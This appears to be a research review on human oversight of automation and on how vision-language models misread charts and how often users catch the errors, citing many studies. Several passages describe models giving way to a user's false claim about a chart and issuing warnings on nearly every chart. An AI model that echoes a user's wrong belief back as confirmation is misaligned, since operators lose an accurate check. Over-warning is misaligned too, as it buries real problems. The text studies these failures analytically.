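The *out-of-the-loop problem* is the loss of situation awareness that can occur when a person supervises an automated process instead of controlling it. They may take longer to notice a failure, or miss it, and may not know what to do when they have to take over. In one study that Gouraud and colleagues review, air traffic controllers who passively watched recorded traffic were poor at spotting conflicts between aircraft.

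In an experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, also in that review, participants who weren't pilots worked on a simulated flight with three tasks: keeping a moving marker on target, managing fuel and monitoring the engines. When they monitored the engines themselves, they detected over 70% of the failures. When automation did the monitoring and they had to catch its failures while doing the other two tasks by hand, the detection rate fell substantially. It didn't fall when supervising the automation was their only job, so supervision alone didn't cause the loss in this experiment. Participants who had other tasks appear to have moved their attention to those tasks.

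Freeing a person from other work doesn't guarantee that they'll watch the system. Casner and Schooler had pilots fly simulated approaches and asked them at intervals what they were thinking about. At higher levels of automation, the pilots thought more about unrelated matters when they weren't interacting with the system. The automation's designers might have hoped that pilots would use this time to plan ahead. Gouraud and colleagues describe a theory in which a person whose mind wanders takes in less, forms a poorer picture of the situation, finds less in it to hold their attention, and so takes in even less. They consider the link between mind wandering and overreliance plausible, but leave open which comes first.

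If supervision erodes awareness, more automation should erode it further. A 2014 meta-analysis of experiments from several fields found roughly this trade-off, in which more automation went with better routine performance and lower workload, but also with a potential loss of situation awareness and manual skill. It concluded that a division of work between person and machine can favour one side of the trade-off or the other, but not both.

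The method makes this finding less firm than it sounds. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, the meta-analysis ranked each study's conditions by degree of automation and its outcomes by which differences were statistically significant, then measured how well the two rankings agreed. Ranks give the direction of an effect but not its size, so a significant fall in awareness scores from 90% to 85% in one study counts the same as a significant fall from 90% to 40% in another. A small study may also show no ranking because it has too few participants to detect a real difference. Jamieson and Skraaning compared the results with findings from complex workplaces, and they doubt that the method can support conclusions about performance, workload or awareness.

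Automation does not always reduce awareness. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, people controlling a changing task had lower workload and higher situation awareness when automation chose among the options, although overall performance was only slightly better. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe mixed results for partly automated cars. Some earlier studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more often with the automation on, and others did not. Automation probably reduces awareness when it removes the reason to look at the process, which may depend more on which part of the job it takes over than on how much is automated.

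### Misunderstanding the report

An attentive operator can still misunderstand an accurate report. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, measured how often this happens with short written answers. Each of 304 US participants judged 12 factual claims and 12 opinions. For a factual claim, they used a slider to rate how likely it was to be true, from 0% to 100%, with 50% blocked. They then read an AI's answer to a related question, indicated whether the answer made the claim true or false, and rated the claim again. For an opinion, they rated their agreement before and after reading an AI comment for or against it. The AI's answers to the factual questions were always correct, but participants didn't know this.

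Participants got the AI's stance backwards in 712 trials (9.8%). In 75% of those trials, their belief then moved against the AI's actual stance, compared with 13% of the trials in which they had understood it. On a factual claim, a correct answer therefore pushed them away from the truth. These rates imply that nearly two-fifths of all moves against the AI followed a misunderstanding. In most of the rest, participants apparently understood the answer but still moved against it.

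Neither more detail nor a more confident tone detectably changed how often people misunderstood. Participants who were unsure of their initial belief were somewhat more likely to misunderstand. They had less of an expectation to test the answer against, which may explain the difference, but Wu and colleagues did not establish that it does.

The analysis was exploratory, and the figure of 9.8% probably includes some careless clicks, since participants had only two options. Participants also reported the AI's stance and their new belief on the same page, so some may have chosen the stance that matched the belief they had already settled on. But the researchers excluded ten people who got fewer than half of the factual claims right, which may have removed some of the worst misunderstandings. The experiment used text claims, with no chart to check.

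A misunderstanding of this kind could hide a system's misreading of a chart. Suppose the system reports "Pump A did not fall below pump B", which is false, and a hurried operator misses the "not". The operator correctly believes that A fell below B and thinks the report agrees, so the operator sees no reason to look again.

### When the system handles the user's false belief

A system that works with people needs to distinguish what the user believes from what is true. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduced KaBLE (Knowledge and Belief Evaluation), a benchmark that tests this with text. One of its tasks has the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The right answer is yes whether or not X is true. Across 15 language models, accuracy was 92.1% when X was true and 54.4% when X was false.

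A later version of the study tested 24 models on 13,000 questions. According to Nature Asia's press summary, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), models from May 2024 onwards were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a false first-person belief than a true one, and older models were 38.6% less likely. The newer models' accuracy dropped by only 1.6% when the false belief was a third person's ("Mary believes that…"), so they had trouble mainly with the user's false beliefs.

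James Zou, one of the researchers, gives an example in Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief*. A user tells a chatbot that he believes people use only 10% of their brains, then asks what fraction he believes they use. The chatbot explains that the idea is a myth but does not report what the user believes. This failure is the opposite of adopting the user's error.

Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, trace the failure to models misunderstanding the task. They gave ten open-weight models (models that anyone can download) KaBLE's 1,000 statements in 18 phrasings. The models were more accurate on true claims than on false ones by 28 percentage points with "I believe" and by 50 points with "I vaguely remember", but with "I seriously doubt" they were 14 points more accurate on false claims. In a sample of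 the models' written reasoning, the models mainly checked whether the claim was true in 42.9% of cases. When the claim was false, they answered correctly in 25.1% of those cases, compared with 75.8% of the others.

That pattern alone could have another cause, so Nguyen and Salim changed the instructions. With four common belief phrases, accuracy on false claims was 48.3% under the original instructions. It rose to 80.7% when the prompt forbade fact-checking and fell to 37.2% when the prompt required it. The models were therefore largely able to do the task but answered a different question. The experiment did not cover closed commercial models or longer conversations, so it is unknown whether the same holds there.

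If a pump operator writes "I think pump A is rising" and the system replies that A is falling, the correction is useful. But the system also has to register that this operator believes A is rising. Otherwise, it can't tell which operators need a warning or what to warn them about.

Nguyen and Salim distinguish the failure they study from *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with the user. KaBLE provides no evidence on whether models do this with charts, because a model can check KaBLE's general claims against what it learned in training, but can check a claim about pump A's last hour only against the image.

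A system can defer to an operator without anything like a wish to please. Suppose a system's reading of the chart makes it 70% likely that pump A fell, but the operator says A rose. If the system treats operators as right nine times in ten, it should compare 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 (A fell and the operator is wrong) with 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 (A rose and the operator is right). The probability that A rose is then 0.27/0.34, or about 79%. Vision-language models may not calculate anything like this, but the example shows that deferring can be reasonable for a system that reads charts poorly and has users who read them well. The harm comes when the operator takes the answer as confirmation. An operator who asks "Pump A is rising, isn't it?" and gets a yes may only have got their own belief back, much as the master of the Royal Majesty got the GPS position back as a buoy sighting.

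A test of whether a model gives way to a user's false claim has to separate this from ordinary misreading. The model must answer a neutral question about a chart ("What did pump A do?") and then the same question with a false claim attached. Only a switch from a right answer to the user's wrong one counts as giving way. If the model was wrong both times, it misread the chart and happened to agree with the user. The test should also include true claims about charts the model first got wrong, because a model that never changes its answer would score perfectly on resisting false claims but be impossible to correct.

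## How do AI systems misread charts?

If a system reports that pump A rose when the chart shows it falling, it made an error somewhere between taking in the image and writing the sentence. Reading a chart takes about five steps, and each has its own typical errors.

### The steps of reading a chart

On the pump chart, A's line falls from 6.0 to 4.0 bar and crosses B's flat line at 5.0 bar halfway through the hour.

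| Step | Correct reading | Possible failure | Resulting report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the marks | Two lines that cross | Following B's line after the crossing instead of A's | "Pump A fell from 6.0 to 5.0 bar" |
| Match them to the legend | The falling line is pump A | Swapping the two colours | "Pump B fell from 6.0 to 4.0 bar" |
| Map positions to the axis | A ends at 4.0 bar | Reading the end of the line half a bar too high | "Pump A fell from 6.0 to 4.5 bar" |
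| Compare | A ends below B | Getting the order of 4.0 and 5.0 backwards | "Pump A ended the hour above pump B" |
| Conclude | A lost pressure and B didn't | Adding a cause that the chart doesn't show | "Pump A has a leak" |

These steps describe the task, but a vision-language model may not carry them out in this order or as separate steps. Researchers mostly infer what went wrong from the answer and the model's written reasoning, which may not accurately reflect how the model reached its answer.

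Duan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do MLLMs See What We See?*, classified 309 wrong answers from four models this way. They used a version of the Visualization Literacy Assessment Test (VLAT), a standard 53-question test of chart reading, with new data in every chart so that the models couldn't rely on having met the originals in training. The models had to choose an answer, explain it in up to five sentences and give the coordinates of up to five points they had used. Three kinds of error concerned what the models took from the image:

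- **Misread colours.** On a map that shades regions by value, a model finds the right region but matches its shade to the wrong interval in the legend, such as 4–6% instead of 6–8%.
- **Misread values.** A model reports 40 for a point that lines up with 50 on the axis.
- **Misplaced attention.** A model understands the question but takes its answer from the wrong bar, segment or point.

The coordinates are the model's own account of where it looked, so they are weak evidence for telling misplaced attention from a misread value.

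A model can also read a chart correctly and still answer wrongly. In one pattern, a model reads two values as 79 and 60 but concludes that the first is smaller. In another, it reaches one answer in its reasoning and then selects a different one. Accuracy can also depend on the order of the answer options. One model's accuracy ranged from 67% to 79% depending on that order in a pilot with 20 questions.

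One question was how many Asian countries on a bar chart had slower internet than South Korea. Claude Sonnet 4 put South Korea at about 14.5 megabits per second and listed ten countries as slower, but it gave the speed of two of them, China and Vietnam, as 16.8. It then answered 11. Without China and Vietnam, the list has eight countries, which is the correct answer. The model read the speeds accurately enough to answer correctly, but it made mistakes in comparing and counting them.

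### Where identification errors enter

Most identification errors happen when a system matches marks to labels. It can easily swap two lines in similar colours, or lose track of a line where it crosses another. Charts made of many coloured segments cause the same problem, and all four models that Duan and colleagues tested did worse on them. Qwen3-VL, the best of the four, got 86.4% of all questions right but only 66.7% of those on pie charts and 52.0% of those on stacked bar charts.

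Duan and colleagues classified many of the errors on such charts as misread values, and suspect that decoding colour and size together makes both harder. Some of those errors may instead be identification errors, in which the AI system took the value from a neighbouring segment.

Models can also misread the labels on an axis. *CHARTOGRAPHER* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) shows a chart on which models had to name the month in which a line peaked. The axis did not label that month, so the models had to work it out from the labels on either side. Of the models shown, only GPT-5.4 did so. The others answered with nearby text.

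In a figure with several panels, a system can read from the wrong one. If one panel shows pressure and the next shows temperature, it can take pump A's line from the temperature panel and report a fall in temperature as a fall in pressure. It can also read the right number and attach the wrong unit. Duan and colleagues' taxonomy has no separate category for wrong panels or units, so it doesn't show how common these errors are.

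Systems that describe camera images can also name the wrong physical object. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (Murlidaran and Eckstein, 2026) compared nine models from 2017 to 2025 on 200 images, half of them film scenes. A 2017 model called a doorway a mirror, and an early version of Gemini called a wall lamp a second gun. When a recent model left out an important object, the researchers asked it whether anything was at that spot and, if so, what. A model that answered no had failed to detect the object, while one that gave the wrong name had detected it but not recognised it.

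Both kinds of error had almost disappeared in the newest models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3. This improvement may not carry over to charts, because a lamp and a gun look different, whereas the lines for pump A and pump B may differ only in colour, and only the legend shows which is which.

### How an early error spreads

Suppose a system mixes up the two pumps' lines but reasons correctly from there: "Pump B lost 2.0 bar in an hour. At this rate it will reach 3.0 bar in another half hour, so someone should inspect pump B first." The subtraction is right and the projection follows from it, but the line belongs to the other pump, so the engineer inspects the wrong one. Checking the arithmetic would not reveal the error, because the system made it while reading the chart.

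Better tools for calculation don't solve this. In April 2024, Polverini and Gregorcic tested ChatGPT-4 with and without a tool that let it write and run code, in *Evaluating vision-capable chatbots in interpreting kinematics graphs*. It scored 40.9% with the tool and 42.4% without it. The chatbot often misread the graph and gave the code the wrong numbers. Another problem was that two-thirds of the responses that used the tool ended without a clear answer, often because the chatbot stopped to ask whether it should continue.

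### Answering from expectation

A model can also give a plausible answer without using the chart. If nearly every global temperature chart in its training data shows a rise, a model can answer "rising" when asked about a new one and usually be right. It will be wrong when the chart shows something unusual, which is when a user most needs an accurate report. Duan and colleagues cite earlier work in which models kept giving consistent answers to chart questions after researchers removed the image.

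Jiang and colleagues tested for this by changing the data in charts while keeping the questions the same, because a model that reads the chart should change its answer when the correct answer changes. They started with 440 chart questions from three benchmarks: ChartQA (mostly conventional charts), CharXiv (figures from scientific papers) and ChartMuseum (varied visualisations, with many questions that depend on visual comparison). For each question, a vision-language model wrote code to redraw the chart, and people reviewed the difficult cases. Software then generated ten versions with altered data and calculated the correct answer for each directly from the data.

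The table shows accuracy on the original charts and then on the altered ones:

| Model | ChartQA | CharXiv | ChartMuseum |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.7% → 91.6% | 77.0% → 80.3% | 70.4% → 55.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.7% → 90.5% | 66.2% → 69.7% | 69.0% → 54.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.7% → 89.7% | 68.2% → 72.6% | 73.2% → 52.9% |

Redrawing the charts doesn't explain the large fall on ChartMuseum. GPT-5.4 scored 71.8% on those charts when they were redrawn with the original data, slightly higher than on the originals. The small rise on CharXiv probably comes from cleaner, sharper images.

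Expectation explains only part of the fall in accuracy. Jiang and colleagues altered the charts for ChartMuseum questions that the nine commercial models had answered correctly on the original chart. On the altered versions, the models were right 57.9% of the time, gave a new wrong answer 32.7% of the time and repeated their original answer, which was now wrong, 9.4% of the time. Repeated answers made up about 22% of the failures (9.4 out of 42.1).

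One repeat involved a chart of a person's activities by age. Asked which "time waster" had lasted longest, Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly answered "Watching TV". In an altered version, a different activity lasted longest, but the model again answered "Watching TV", and its explanation fitted the original chart better than the altered one. This suggests that the model remembered the original, though Jiang and colleagues point out that it may simply have misread a chart with a similar overall shape. Some altered charts, such as the one with the missing month, were also harder than the originals.

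The models adapted best when the answer was printed on the chart. In one example, they had to add up parliamentary seats that the chart gave as numbers. When the total changed from 47 to 72, all the models shown got it right. This suggests that a system will read "4.0 bar" on the pump chart more reliably if the number is printed beside the line than if it has to judge the line's height.

### Misleading designs and damaged images

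An accurate chart can still mislead. If the pressure axis has high values at the bottom, pump A's line climbs as the pump's pressure falls. A system that reads the slope of the line without checking the axis will report a rise in pressure.

Mahbub, Islam and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Chart Deception*, tested ten models on eight misleading chart designs. They made 800 pairs of charts, each pair showing the same data in a normal and a misleading design. They asked the same neutral question about both charts, with answers on a seven-point scale. Inverting the vertical axis caused a statistically significant shift in the answers of all ten models. Stretching or squashing the chart did so for nine models, and starting a bar chart's axis above zero did so for seven. These counts don't show how often an answer was badly wrong. In one example with an inverted axis, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified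 the inversion and adjusted its answer, while other models did not.

Newer models are still poor at pointing out misleading chart designs. In *LLMs have Visualization Literacy*, Seto, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave three models a list of misleading features and asked which ones each chart contained. The researchers had corrected 285 of the charts to remove the problem. On those charts, Claude Opus 4.5 reported 250 misleading features, GPT-5.2 Pro 418 and Gemini 3 Flash 625, more than two per chart. The most common false alarm was that something was too small, which is partly a matter of taste. Even so, a model's warnings are of little use to readers if it warns about nearly every chart.

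Poor images are a separate problem. Shin, Sampson and colleagues (2025), in *Losing the Plot*, took 100 fairly complex charts, degraded them in various ways and asked three models to find the one false statement about each. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Image | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 70% | 76% | 88% |
| Severe compression | 61% | 75% | 85% |
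| Severe contrast change | 63% | 57% | 57% |
| Severe motion blur | 49% | 45% | 77% |
| Important parts covered | 60% | 65% | 76% |

In the last row, the researchers covered at most 7% of the image, choosing places such as axis labels and legends. Covering a similar area in a corner did less damage. A pop-up window that hides part of a legend on an operator's screen can have the same effect.

The models seldom mentioned that anything was wrong with the image, with blur the main exception. Claude Sonnet 4 flagged the quality or asked for clarification on 25 of the 100 charts with severe motion blur. With a severe contrast change, it did so once, although its accuracy had fallen by 19 points. So the lack of a warning doesn't mean the image was good enough to read.

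### Kinematics graphs, 2023 to 2026

Tests with physics graphs show how quickly AI systems have improved at reading charts. The Test of Understanding Graphs in Kinematics has 26 questions about graphs of position, velocity and acceleration, each with five options, so guessing gives a score of about 20%. *Stress Testing a Multimodal Large Language Model Grading Assistant* (2026) summarises the well-known mistakes students make with such graphs, such as confusing the height of a line with its slope or treating the graph as a picture of an object's path.

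ChatGPT-4 scored 41.7% in October 2023, when it became the first widely available chatbot to accept images. Polverini and Gregorcic describe this as about the level of high school students. ChatGPT-4 scored 42.4% in April 2024, and ChatGPT-4o scored 58.6% a month later. Polverini and Gregorcic also tested six chatbots from other companies that spring. Those scored between 15.6% and 34.7%, and four did no better than guessing.

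The chatbots were best at questions about method, averaging 95% on one that asked for a suitable strategy. They were consistently poor at comparing the areas under different graphs. In terms of the five steps, a chatbot could often explain how to get an answer from a graph but could not find and measure the relevant part of it.

Yang and Chen (2025), in *GPT-5 Model Corrected GPT-4V's Chart Reading Errors, Not Prompting*, collected 107 chart questions that GPT-4V, an earlier model, had got wrong every time. GPT-5 beat GPT-4o on them by roughly 20 to 40 percentage points. GPT-4o is a fairer comparison than GPT-4V because the questions were chosen for GPT-4V's failures, so almost any model would look good against it. Adding a description of the chart to the prompt didn't help.

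GPT-5 got over 80% of the basic graph-literacy questions right. It consistently failed only one of them, reading a bar as 24% when the official answer was 25%. That failure is debatable, because a line drawn across from the top of the bar is closer to 24%. GPT-5 still did poorly on charts with misleading designs and on harder numerical questions.

*AI is ready, but are the students?* (Stone, Zhang and Utter, 2026) found that GPT-5 was markedly more accurate than GPT-4 on the kinematics test itself. The scores from 2023 and 2024 therefore don't indicate how accurate current systems are.

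### Scores in 2026

On simple charts, recent models outperform most people. Seto and colleagues wrote their own version of VLAT and asked three models each of its 53 questions 120 times. Gemini 3 Flash was right 93.7% of the time, GPT-5.2 Pro 91.1% and Claude Opus 4.5 79.9%. Claude's score is too low because the marking software was designed to read a single letter and sometimes rejected correct answers that came with a long explanation. GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash each did better than the general public on 47 of the 53 questions, although the public had taken the original VLAT, which used different data.

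The averages hide some questions that models almost always got wrong:

| Question | General public | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a value from a scatterplot | 85% | 0% | 33% | 7% |
| Find an extreme value on a stacked area chart | 97% | 0% | 0% | 35% |
| Compare values on a shaded map | 92% | 96% | 1% | 100% |

Guessing would give 25% on the first two questions and 50% on the third, so a score near zero means a model is repeating the same mistake. When all three models do badly, the question may be flawed. The map question is unlikely to be flawed, because two of the three models almost always answered it correctly.

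Scores also vary a lot between studies. Duan and colleagues measured only 49.1% for GPT-5 on their version of the same test. They used an earlier model, different charts and a "not sure" option, and it isn't clear how much each contributed to the gap. A single benchmark score is therefore a poor guide to how a model will do on a particular control room's charts. The newest models in any of these chart tests are GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

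In *Artificial Incompetence*, Graczyk, Hunt and Rao compared six AI tools with 1,084 students at eight US colleges and universities. The two Gemini tools got 91% of the questions right, the ChatGPT and Copilot tools got 76–79%, and the students averaged 51.8%. But when the right answer was "cannot be determined", the ChatGPT and Copilot tools got 55% right and the students 36.8%. The tools' explanations suggested that they were using information from outside the graph. Using outside information in this way is a failure at the last of the five steps, like reporting a leak in pump A when the chart shows only that its pressure fell.

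### What a low error rate means over hundreds of reports

Suppose each report from a system makes one statement, and 95% of the reports are right. An operator who reads 500 reports will see about 25 false ones. If the operator catches 75% of those, about six will go unnoticed.

A short trial can easily turn up no errors. If each report has a 95% chance of being correct and errors occur independently, the chance that 20 reports are all correct is 36% (0.95²⁰). Longer reports are also more likely to contain an error. If each of four statements independently has a 98% chance of being right, all four are right only 92% of the time (0.98⁴), so about 39 of 500 such reports will contain at least one error.

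In practice, errors are unlikely to be independent. GPT-5.2 Pro answered 41 of the 53 questions in Seto and colleagues' test correctly every time, so all its errors fell on the other 12, where its accuracy works out to about 61%. An operator whose charts resemble those in the 12 questions would get errors in nearly four of every ten reports, although the model's overall error rate is about 9%.

Asking the same question again may not correct a misreading. When Jiang and colleagues ran their ChartMuseum test two more times with five GPT models, 216 of the 321 failures recurred on the same question both times, though not always on the same altered chart.

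A system that misreads 5% of 500 charts could read all 475 line charts correctly and misread all 25 scatterplots. An operator who checked every line-chart report would find no mistakes, but would still have no reason to trust the next report on a scatterplot.

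## How often do users notice a misreading?

Nobody seems to have directly measured how often users notice a misreading. A simple experiment would show people a chart beside a written report, make some of the report's statements false, and count how many false statements they catch and how many true ones they reject. Searches of recent preprints turned up no such experiment, though medical research on heart traces with faulty computer readings may include one. The nearest evidence comes from people who made charts with ChatGPT, students who dealt with a chatbot's wrong answers, and blind people who use AI apps to describe their surroundings.

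"Noticing" also covers several different behaviours. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) sorts earlier experiments by whether they measured skepticism (doubting an answer), verification (checking it) or reliance (using it). A user can do one of these without the others. For example, an operator can doubt a report about pump A without looking at the chart, or look at the chart and still get it wrong. An operator who ignores a false report may not have realised it was false.

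### Novices making charts with ChatGPT

In *Vibe Visualizing*, Lee, Ward and colleagues (2026) studied 20 people who made and interpreted charts with ChatGPT. The participants were 18 to 30 years old and had no training or professional experience in data science, visualisation or graphic design. Each worked with a dataset on either films or cars and did three tasks with no time limit, such as showing a film investor which genres usually perform better. After each task, participants wrote down three to five insights, which could be their own or ChatGPT's, and filled in a short survey.

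The 60 sessions produced 178 charts. Three researchers reviewed the logs together and marked problems, including misinterpretations by ChatGPT on 33 of the charts. They found only three attempts by participants to verify the data. On average, participants rated their confidence at 3.73 out of 5, their satisfaction at 3.93, and their intention to verify the output at 2.93.

Neither 3 nor 33 is the right number for calculating a detection rate, so dividing them to get 9% would be a mistake. The researchers' category of misinterpretation includes true statements that a reader couldn't easily confirm from the chart. Among ChatGPT's 60 opening replies, they counted 12 statements about information the chart didn't show, such as a comment on film budgets when the chart showed only return on investment. They counted another 13 that the chart did support but that were hard to check, in one case because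 several categories had the same colour and the marks overlapped.

ChatGPT also made plainly false statements about charts that participants had in front of them. It called some charts colour-coded when they weren't, and wrongly explained the diamonds on a box plot, a chart that summarises how values are spread. Lee and colleagues count four wrong descriptions of chart elements but give no total for all false statements.

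The three checks were mostly questions about equations or about how ChatGPT had combined the data, and they weren't comparisons of the text with the chart. The count also covers only what participants typed, so it wouldn't include anyone who saw that the text and chart disagreed and ignored the text.

The insights that participants wrote down are better evidence of what they believed. Eleven were false. None of the eleven came from ChatGPT's text, and ten concerned charts with design faults or clutter. Participants wrote three to five insights per session, or 180 to 300 in all, so roughly 4 to 6% were false. The study therefore doesn't show that users adopted ChatGPT's misreadings, nor does it show that they spotted them, because participants could choose which of ChatGPT's statements to use and may simply have passed over the false ones.

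Participants reacted to faults they could see in the charts. They tried 16 times to remove clutter, though 11 attempts failed. They checked ChatGPT's claims much less, even when they had doubts. Eight participants expressed skepticism about its output, but only two of them made one of the three recorded checks. In 23 sessions, the participant left most decisions to ChatGPT and never questioned its output, and about two-thirds of those sessions ended after a single prompt.

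Comparing the text with the chart wouldn't have exposed every problem. Two participants got almost identical line charts of film budgets and earnings that showed opposite trends, because ChatGPT had averaged each year's figures for one of them and added them up for the other. A description could match either chart and still give a misleading answer to the question. In the pump example, the operator can check the AI's report against a chart that comes from independent sensors. These participants mostly had nothing independent to check against, because ChatGPT made both the charts and the commentary.

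### Warnings and expertise

Perhaps people would check more if someone warned them, or if they knew the subject better. The evidence on both is thin.

*The Role of Visualization in LLM-Assisted Knowledge Graph Systems* (2025) describes a study of LinkQ, a system that uses a language model to answer questions from a database of linked facts. The researchers told all participants at the start that LinkQ could be wrong, and caution icons marked where errors could occur. Participants still justified wrong outputs they were unsure about, even when they knew the data well. One tried to make sense of an answer by supposing that "a second one came out recently". In cases like this, people notice something odd and then explain it away, so counting their doubts would overstate how many errors they caught. The researchers suspect that LinkQ's visual displays made participants overconfident, but this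 is an impression from what participants said as they worked.

In *VizCopilot* (2025), a study of a workplace chatbot that displays the documents it draws on, participants checked answers less when the request felt simple. They judged simplicity inconsistently and often wrongly. A request like "What did pump A do over the last hour?" feels simple, but nobody tested chart questions like that one.

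Experts may at least look at the picture. *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026) examines how scientists who study where molecules and cells lie within tissue work with AI. The scientists reported relying on images more than on any other resource, and the researchers' record of their behaviour matched their reports. But the researchers caution that "Higher reliance does not establish better error detection." A biologist can study an image closely and still miss a region that the AI has mislabelled. To measure how often this happens, the researchers would need to know which analyses contained errors and count how many of those errors the biologists caught.

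### A statistics chatbot with planted errors

In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) did plant errors, although in statistics lessons and not in descriptions of charts. They programmed a chatbot for an introductory course to make specific factual errors about the topics learners were studying. The 177 participants, who were college students and adult learners, could ask the chatbot for help, read an online textbook or use a search engine while working through practice problems. They could report a problem with a button under every reply, and the researchers paid a small bonus to encourage this.

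Learners had only about a 15% chance of reporting a chatbot's error, according to *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (Stevens News, 2025), an account published by the lead researcher's university. Learners whose chatbot made errors got 25 to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60 to 66% for those whose chatbot made none. Undetected errors also lowered learners' belief in their own ability to succeed.

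The study was quasi-experimental, which usually means that participants were not assigned to groups purely at random. Li and colleagues used statistical methods to estimate the effect of the errors under those conditions. Other differences between the groups could explain part of the gap in practice scores, but the gap is at least 30 percentage points, so those differences would have to be very large to explain all of it.

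Non-native English speakers and people with less experience of chatbots were among the learners who reported fewer errors. Participants with less trust in the chatbot correctly reported its errors more often. Practice scores fell furthest among women and among people who knew less about statistics beforehand, so the groups whose scores fell most weren't simply the groups that reported the fewest errors. One possible reason is that a learner who already knows some statistics can miss the chatbot's error and still solve the problem correctly.

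Learners may have noticed more errors than they reported. A learner might have seen an error and not bothered to click, or suspected one without being sure enough to report it. The bonus should have reduced this underreporting, and the practice scores suggest that it was not common. If most learners had recognised the errors and disregarded them, their scores probably wouldn't have fallen by half. However, some may have realised that the chatbot was wrong without being able to work out the right answer.

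Stevens News gives no figure for how often learners reported replies that were correct, so we can't tell from the 15% whether learners spotted a few real errors or occasionally pressed the button on a hunch. The 15% is also a poor estimate of how often users notice a misread chart. These learners were new to statistics and needed knowledge they didn't yet have or had to look up to catch an error, whereas a pump operator only has to look at the line on the chart.

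### Students judging answers to questions with images

Deutsch and Oca (2026) found a much higher detection rate in *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*. They showed 38 engineering students four physics questions, two on mechanics and two on electricity and magnetism. Each question was an image with an answer from GPT-5.1 and a short explanation below it. Two of the four answers were wrong. The students said whether each answer was correct and how confident they were.

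| | GPT-5.1's answer was wrong | GPT-5.1's answer was correct |
|---|---|---|
| Student rejected it | 70 | 16 |
| Student accepted it | 6 | 60 |
| Total judgments | 76 | 76 |

The detection rate was 92% (70 of 76), and the rate of wrongful rejection was 21% (16 of 76). The students were therefore better at rejecting wrong answers than at accepting correct ones. Two sentences in the paper's results section state the reverse, but the discussion section matches the counts. The paper concludes that engineering students don't reliably detect wrong answers, which is harsh given the 92% detection rate.

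Neither figure is precise. The 76 judgments of wrong answers covered only two answers, and 12 of the 16 wrongful rejections came from a single question about electricity and magnetism. A different pair of questions could have changed both rates considerably. The students were also volunteers from one university who had taken, or were taking, a course in the subject.

The study comes closer to the chart problem than the statistics chatbot does, because the students could see the same image that GPT-5.1 received. But they were judging an answer to a physics question, so a student could see everything in the image and still not know enough about mechanics or electricity to tell which answer was right.

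Deutsch and Oca also report that students who used AI more often were worse at detecting wrong answers. The correlation was −0.36, where −1 would mean that ranking students by AI use exactly reversed their ranking by score. But the score was the number of correct judgments out of four, which included accepting correct answers as well as detecting wrong ones. Of the students' 22 mistakes, 16 were rejections of correct answers, so the result could mean that frequent AI users are too suspicious rather than too trusting. In the other study of students, Li and colleagues found that people with less chatbot experience reported fewer errors. The two findings conflict only if both scores measure detection, which the score out of four mostly does not.

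Programmers seem to do worse than these engineering students. Deutsch and Oca cite a study of ChatGPT's answers to questions from Stack Overflow, a help website for programmers. More than half of the answers contained errors, and participants missed the errors in nearly 40% of cases.

### Why a detection rate needs a second number

An operator who rejects more statements will catch more errors but will also reject more true statements, especially when most of the statements are true. Half of the answers in the physics test were wrong, which limited the number of wrongful rejections. Most systems that anyone would install in a control room are right far more often, so an equally suspicious operator would wrongly reject more of their statements.

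Suppose again that an operator reads 500 reports, 25 false and 475 true. The first row of the table uses the students' two rates. In the second row, the detection rate is the same, but the operator rejects only about 2% of true reports.

| Operator | False reports caught (of 25) | True reports rejected (of 475) | Share of rejections that were justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges as the students did | 23 | 100 | 19% |
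| Same detection rate, few wrongful rejections | 23 | 10 | 70% |
| Rejects everything | 25 | 475 | 5% |
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | – |

The first two operators both have a detection rate of 92%, but the first raises 123 objections, and four out of five are mistaken. Colleagues who have to follow up on these objections may soon start ignoring them.

The students' rates probably wouldn't be the same in this setting. Someone who finds that nearly every report is true will presumably become more willing to accept the next one, and so will wrongly reject fewer true reports but also detect fewer false ones. A study should therefore report how many of its statements were false, along with its rates of detection and wrongful rejection.

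Some researchers already measure enough to calculate both. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), participants judged 15 AI-generated answers about three articles, and the researchers recorded two percentages: how many answers participants accepted, and how many judgments were right. If the share of wrong answers is also known, the detection rate follows:

detection rate = ½ × [1 + (accuracy − acceptance) / share of answers that were wrong]

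In the physics test, half of the 152 answers were wrong. Students accepted 66 answers (43.4%) and judged 130 correctly (85.5%). The formula gives ½ × [1 + (0.855 − 0.434) / 0.5], which is 92%, the same as the direct count. Accuracy and acceptance both include the correct answers that students accepted, so subtracting acceptance from accuracy removes these and leaves the wrong answers they rejected minus the wrong answers they accepted.

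A simpler way is to report people's accuracy separately for correct and incorrect answers. *HoT* (2025) does this for people who checked a language model's solutions to arithmetic and reading problems.

The second number is especially important when judging attempts to make people more careful. In *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, a follow-up to the statistics study, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot that always expressed uncertainty. Learners adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but the effects on their learning were mixed. If a chatbot sounds unsure about everything, learners can't use its tone to tell which answers are wrong, and some may have rejected correct answers too.

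### Why 15% and 92% can both be true

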